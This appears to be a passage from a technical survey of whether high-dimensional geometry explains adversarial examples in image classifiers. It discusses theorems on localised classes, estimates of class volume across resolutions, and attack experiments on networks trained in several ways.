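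It is easy to build a more robust network for the enlarged digits by averaging each block and passing the result to the network for small images. The new network is at least b times as robust in L2 as the one for small images. Ordinary training did not find such a solution, possibly because of the weights it starts from. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that untrained networks with random weights become more sensitive to their inputs as the dimension grows.

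With adversarial training, the change needed to fool a network doubled between 28 × 28 and 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the limit. At each size, the networks went abruptly from highly robust to highly vulnerable once the permitted change passed a threshold. This led Shafahi and colleagues to suspect that the networks were close to the limit. The doubling is only weak evidence of that, because it would also occur if the networks reached half of the limit at every size.

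Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets of almost the same dimension. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The number of dimensions therefore can't explain why the CIFAR-10 networks were so much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. If their conjecture about more varied images is right, the limit on robustness is lower for CIFAR-10.

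The comparison can't distinguish a lower limit from weaker networks. CIFAR-10 is also a harder task, on which adversarially trained networks make many more errors even without an attack. Prescott and colleagues found a half-space that hardly grows under changes of 8/255. This is evidence against the conjecture, at least in L-infinity.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged digits too simple to settle whether dimension matters for natural images. Higher resolution adds real detail to a photograph, so the extra pixels are neither exact copies of the original ones nor independent of them. In 2026 they compared the same photographs at several resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to make as the resolution increased.

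## Data for which the theorems say nothing

That finding supports the theorems only if photographs meet their conditions. A class-region theorem gives no guarantee for a class that occupies too little of the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a very small volume, and that such a classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

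They called such classes concentrated. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) renamed them localised, because concentration of measure is a different property. A class can have both. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a small cube inside the unit cube. Shrinking the small cube makes the class more localised but does not change its concentration function in Hamming distance.

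### A robust classifier needs a localised class

Pal and colleagues call a classifier robust if, for all but a share δ of inputs, it gives the correct label after every change of L2 length up to ε. They assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from its edge. Let V be the volume of the region to which the classifier gives a certain class's label. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a set of volume at most

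V·exp(−nε).

With K equally common classes, the same is true of every class if Kδ replaces δ. The proof again uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality:

1. The failure rate averaged over the classes is at most δ, so some class has a failure rate of at most δ. Let A be the region with that class's label, and let A' contain the points of A that are farther than ε from any other label. A' holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
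2. The ε-expansion of A' stays inside A. By Brunn–Minkowski, the n-th root of its volume is at least the n-th root of the volume of A' plus ε times the n-th root of the unit ball's volume.
3. The unit ball is at least as large as A. The volume of A' is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ·V, which is at most V·exp(−nε).

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the class has to fit into about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its region's volume. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the assumption about the edge already confines every class to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which takes up the same fraction of the whole ball. The theorem adds only that some class is this small relative to its own region.

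The 2024 version for Hamming distance needs no assumption about the edge. It is the class-region theorem for the unit cube in reverse. If a classifier withstands changes to k values, at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a volume of at most exp(−k²/n)/(1 − V). Pal and colleagues infer that ImageNet is localised, since people still recognise a photograph after a few pixels change. But for n = 150,528 and V = ½, the bound exceeds 1 for ten changes, so withstanding them implies nothing. Withstanding changes to a tenth of the values would imply a volume below 10⁻⁶⁵³.

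### Classes that are far apart

Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. For the converse, Pal and colleagues suppose that each class k has a set S_k with at least 1 − δ of its probability, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of any other class's set. A classifier then exists that fails on at most δ + γ of inputs under changes of length ε:

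1. Give label k to every point that is within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other class's set. Label the remaining points arbitrarily.
2. Take an input of class k that lies in S_k and farther than 2ε from every other set. After a change of length ε, it is still within ε of S_k and farther than ε from the others, so its label is still k.
3. The classifier can fail only on the other inputs, which make up at most δ + γ of the class.

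The proof uses only the distances between the sets, not their volumes. But in a concentrated space, two sets that are far apart can't both be large. If they are more than 2ε apart, at least one has volume at most α(ε). Otherwise the ε-expansion of each would fill more than half of the space, and the two expansions would overlap.

Pal and colleagues suggest that a different construction might need a separation of only ε, but this is impossible in general. If a task has only two possible inputs, one from each class, and they are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move either one to the midpoint, where any classifier is wrong for one of the two classes.

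Pal and colleagues' main example is on the unit sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with its distance from the pole uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. Pal and colleagues put the decision boundary at the edge of the small class, where changes of 0.05 fool the classifier on half of that class. If the boundary is instead 0.6 from the pole, then in 500 dimensions changes of up to 0.5 never fool the classifier on the small class. They fool it on fewer than one in 10²⁶ points of the large class, because nearly all of that class lies close to the equator.

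The class-region theorem gives no guarantee for either class. The small class has infinite density at the pole, so U is infinite. The large class's label covers almost the whole sphere, but the theorem requires a label that covers at most half.

The error-region guarantee still applies when a class is localised. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.5, and the classifier mislabels 1% of it. At least 99% of the class then lies within 0.93 of an error, half the distance for the full unit cube. To be robust to changes of that size, a classifier must mislabel far less than 1% of the class.

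The theorems also don't show how to check their conditions on real data, as Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They derive computable conditions for Gaussian classes, using ellipsoids as the sets S_k. For real images, they apply a classifier based on these ellipsoids to the output of a pretrained network, and prove that the classifier's guarantee weakens gradually as that output departs from a mixture of Gaussians.

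### Estimating the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how localised image classes are in three datasets. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 has 30 kinds of dish, and ResynthDB has pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator. The researchers shrank the same images to several resolutions.

Each class's images were enclosed in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which they vary most. If the box has volume exp(−λn), the rate λ measures how small it is per dimension. A rate of 0.80 corresponds to a geometric mean side length of 0.45, and a rate of 2.91 to 0.054.

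To compare these rates with the unit-cube bound, let D = ε²/n be the mean squared change per colour value. A class inside the box has a density bound U of at least exp(λn), so the guaranteed probability of an error or an adversarial example is no better than

1 − exp(n(λ − πD)) / (2π√(nD)).

This is positive only when D exceeds roughly λ/π. The table gives rates averaged over the classes and the L2 distance at which the guarantee begins for images of 96 × 96 pixels. The cube containing these images has a diagonal of length 166.

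| Dataset | Rate at 32 × 32 | Rate at 96 × 96 | Guarantee begins at (96 × 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 160 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 141 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 154 |

Real attacks are far smaller than the changes the guarantee covers. On VegSeed at 64 × 64 pixels, a mean squared change of 0.00067 was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, while the guarantee begins at about 0.58. At the attack's size, the formula's lower bound on the probability is about −10⁹⁷⁰⁰, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative.

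### What the boxes can distort

A box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions. At 96 × 96 pixels an image has 27,648 values, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe the enlarged set as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. The width of the box in many directions may depend more on which alterations they chose than on how much seeds differ.

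The box is also too thin because there are barely more images than dimensions. For independent Gaussian samples, this effect would add about 0.4 to the rate at 96 × 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32 × 32. It would account for less than a fifth of the rise on VegSeed. However, a class probably fills only a small part of its box, so its true volume may be much smaller than the estimate.

None of this is likely to make the bound informative about the VegSeed attack, because that would require a rate below about 0.002. The rise in the rate also doesn't show that robust classification has become easier. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, which makes the box thinner. As with the enlarged digits, the volume can fall to zero while the best achievable robustness relative to image size stays the same.

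The estimates also don't show whether the classes are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think determining this is generally intractable for real images. Pal and colleagues argue that image classes probably are separated, because a small change to a picture of a dog does not turn it into a picture of a cat.

### Attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks. For each dataset and each of four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, they combined four architectures with four training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, and training on images cleaned by JPEG compression or by a denoising program. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

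On Food-30 and ResynthDB, all 16 combinations needed less change per value at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64, by factors from about 5 to more than 300. The next table gives the change per value, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution. The last two columns give the extra change needed to produce a chosen wrong label, averaged over the possible labels.

| Dataset | Any wrong label, 64 × 64 | Any wrong label, 400 × 400 | Extra for a chosen label, 64 × 64 | Extra for a chosen label, 400 × 400 |
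|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 43 | 1,880 | 54 |
| Food-30 | 315 | 57 | 805 | 92 |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 3.3 | 175 | 9.5 |

The extra perturbation needed to force a particular label, rather than any wrong one, shrank on all three datasets, largely because attacks in general needed smaller perturbations. For the hardest target label, the ratio of targeted to untargeted perturbation size fell from 6.3 to 3.1 on VegSeed and from 5.5 to 4.4 on Food-30, but stayed at 6.5 on ResynthDB.

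The larger images have 39 times as many values. If the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example had stayed constant, as in the cube bound with a fixed U, the mean squared change per value would have fallen 39-fold. If the added pixels had only repeated existing ones, the smallest achievable mean squared change would not have fallen. It fell 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and 22-fold on ResynthDB. The L2 norm of the attacks therefore grew, from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, but more slowly than the L2 norm of the images.

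Part of the fall for adversarially trained networks may come from how they were trained. The researchers used at most 200 attack steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If that size is an L2 length, as is usual for this attack, the networks were never trained on changes longer than 2, and a change of that length alters each value much less in a large image than in a small one. This limit can't explain the falls under the other three training methods.

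### Vulnerability without a guarantee

As resolution rises, the estimated U grows so fast that the cube bound becomes even less informative about small changes, yet the networks become easier to fool. The theorem is still true, but it cannot explain these results. The localisation theorems do not predict that the networks should be robust either, since they show that a robust classifier may exist, not that training will find it. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, reported in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues found possible error regions much more robust than those of the best trained networks, which also suggests that geometry alone does not explain the networks' vulnerability.

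*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes an explanation based on the classifier. The paper estimates that real images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 directions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. If the images assigned to each label spread through nearly the whole cube, every image is likely to be close to some that are assigned the wrong label. Across 18 networks, those whose assigned images varied in fewer directions were more robust.

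Their sampling method complicates this argument. They started from random noise, which varies in every direction, and altered it until the network was confident, so the samples will look high-dimensional whenever small alterations are enough. The measurement may therefore partly reflect the vulnerability it is meant to explain.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone may not explain adversarial examples. They leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes mainly from that geometry, from the structure of real images or from the properties of deep networks. Their experiments can't separate these causes, because increasing the image resolution adds dimensions but also changes the data and what the networks learn from it.
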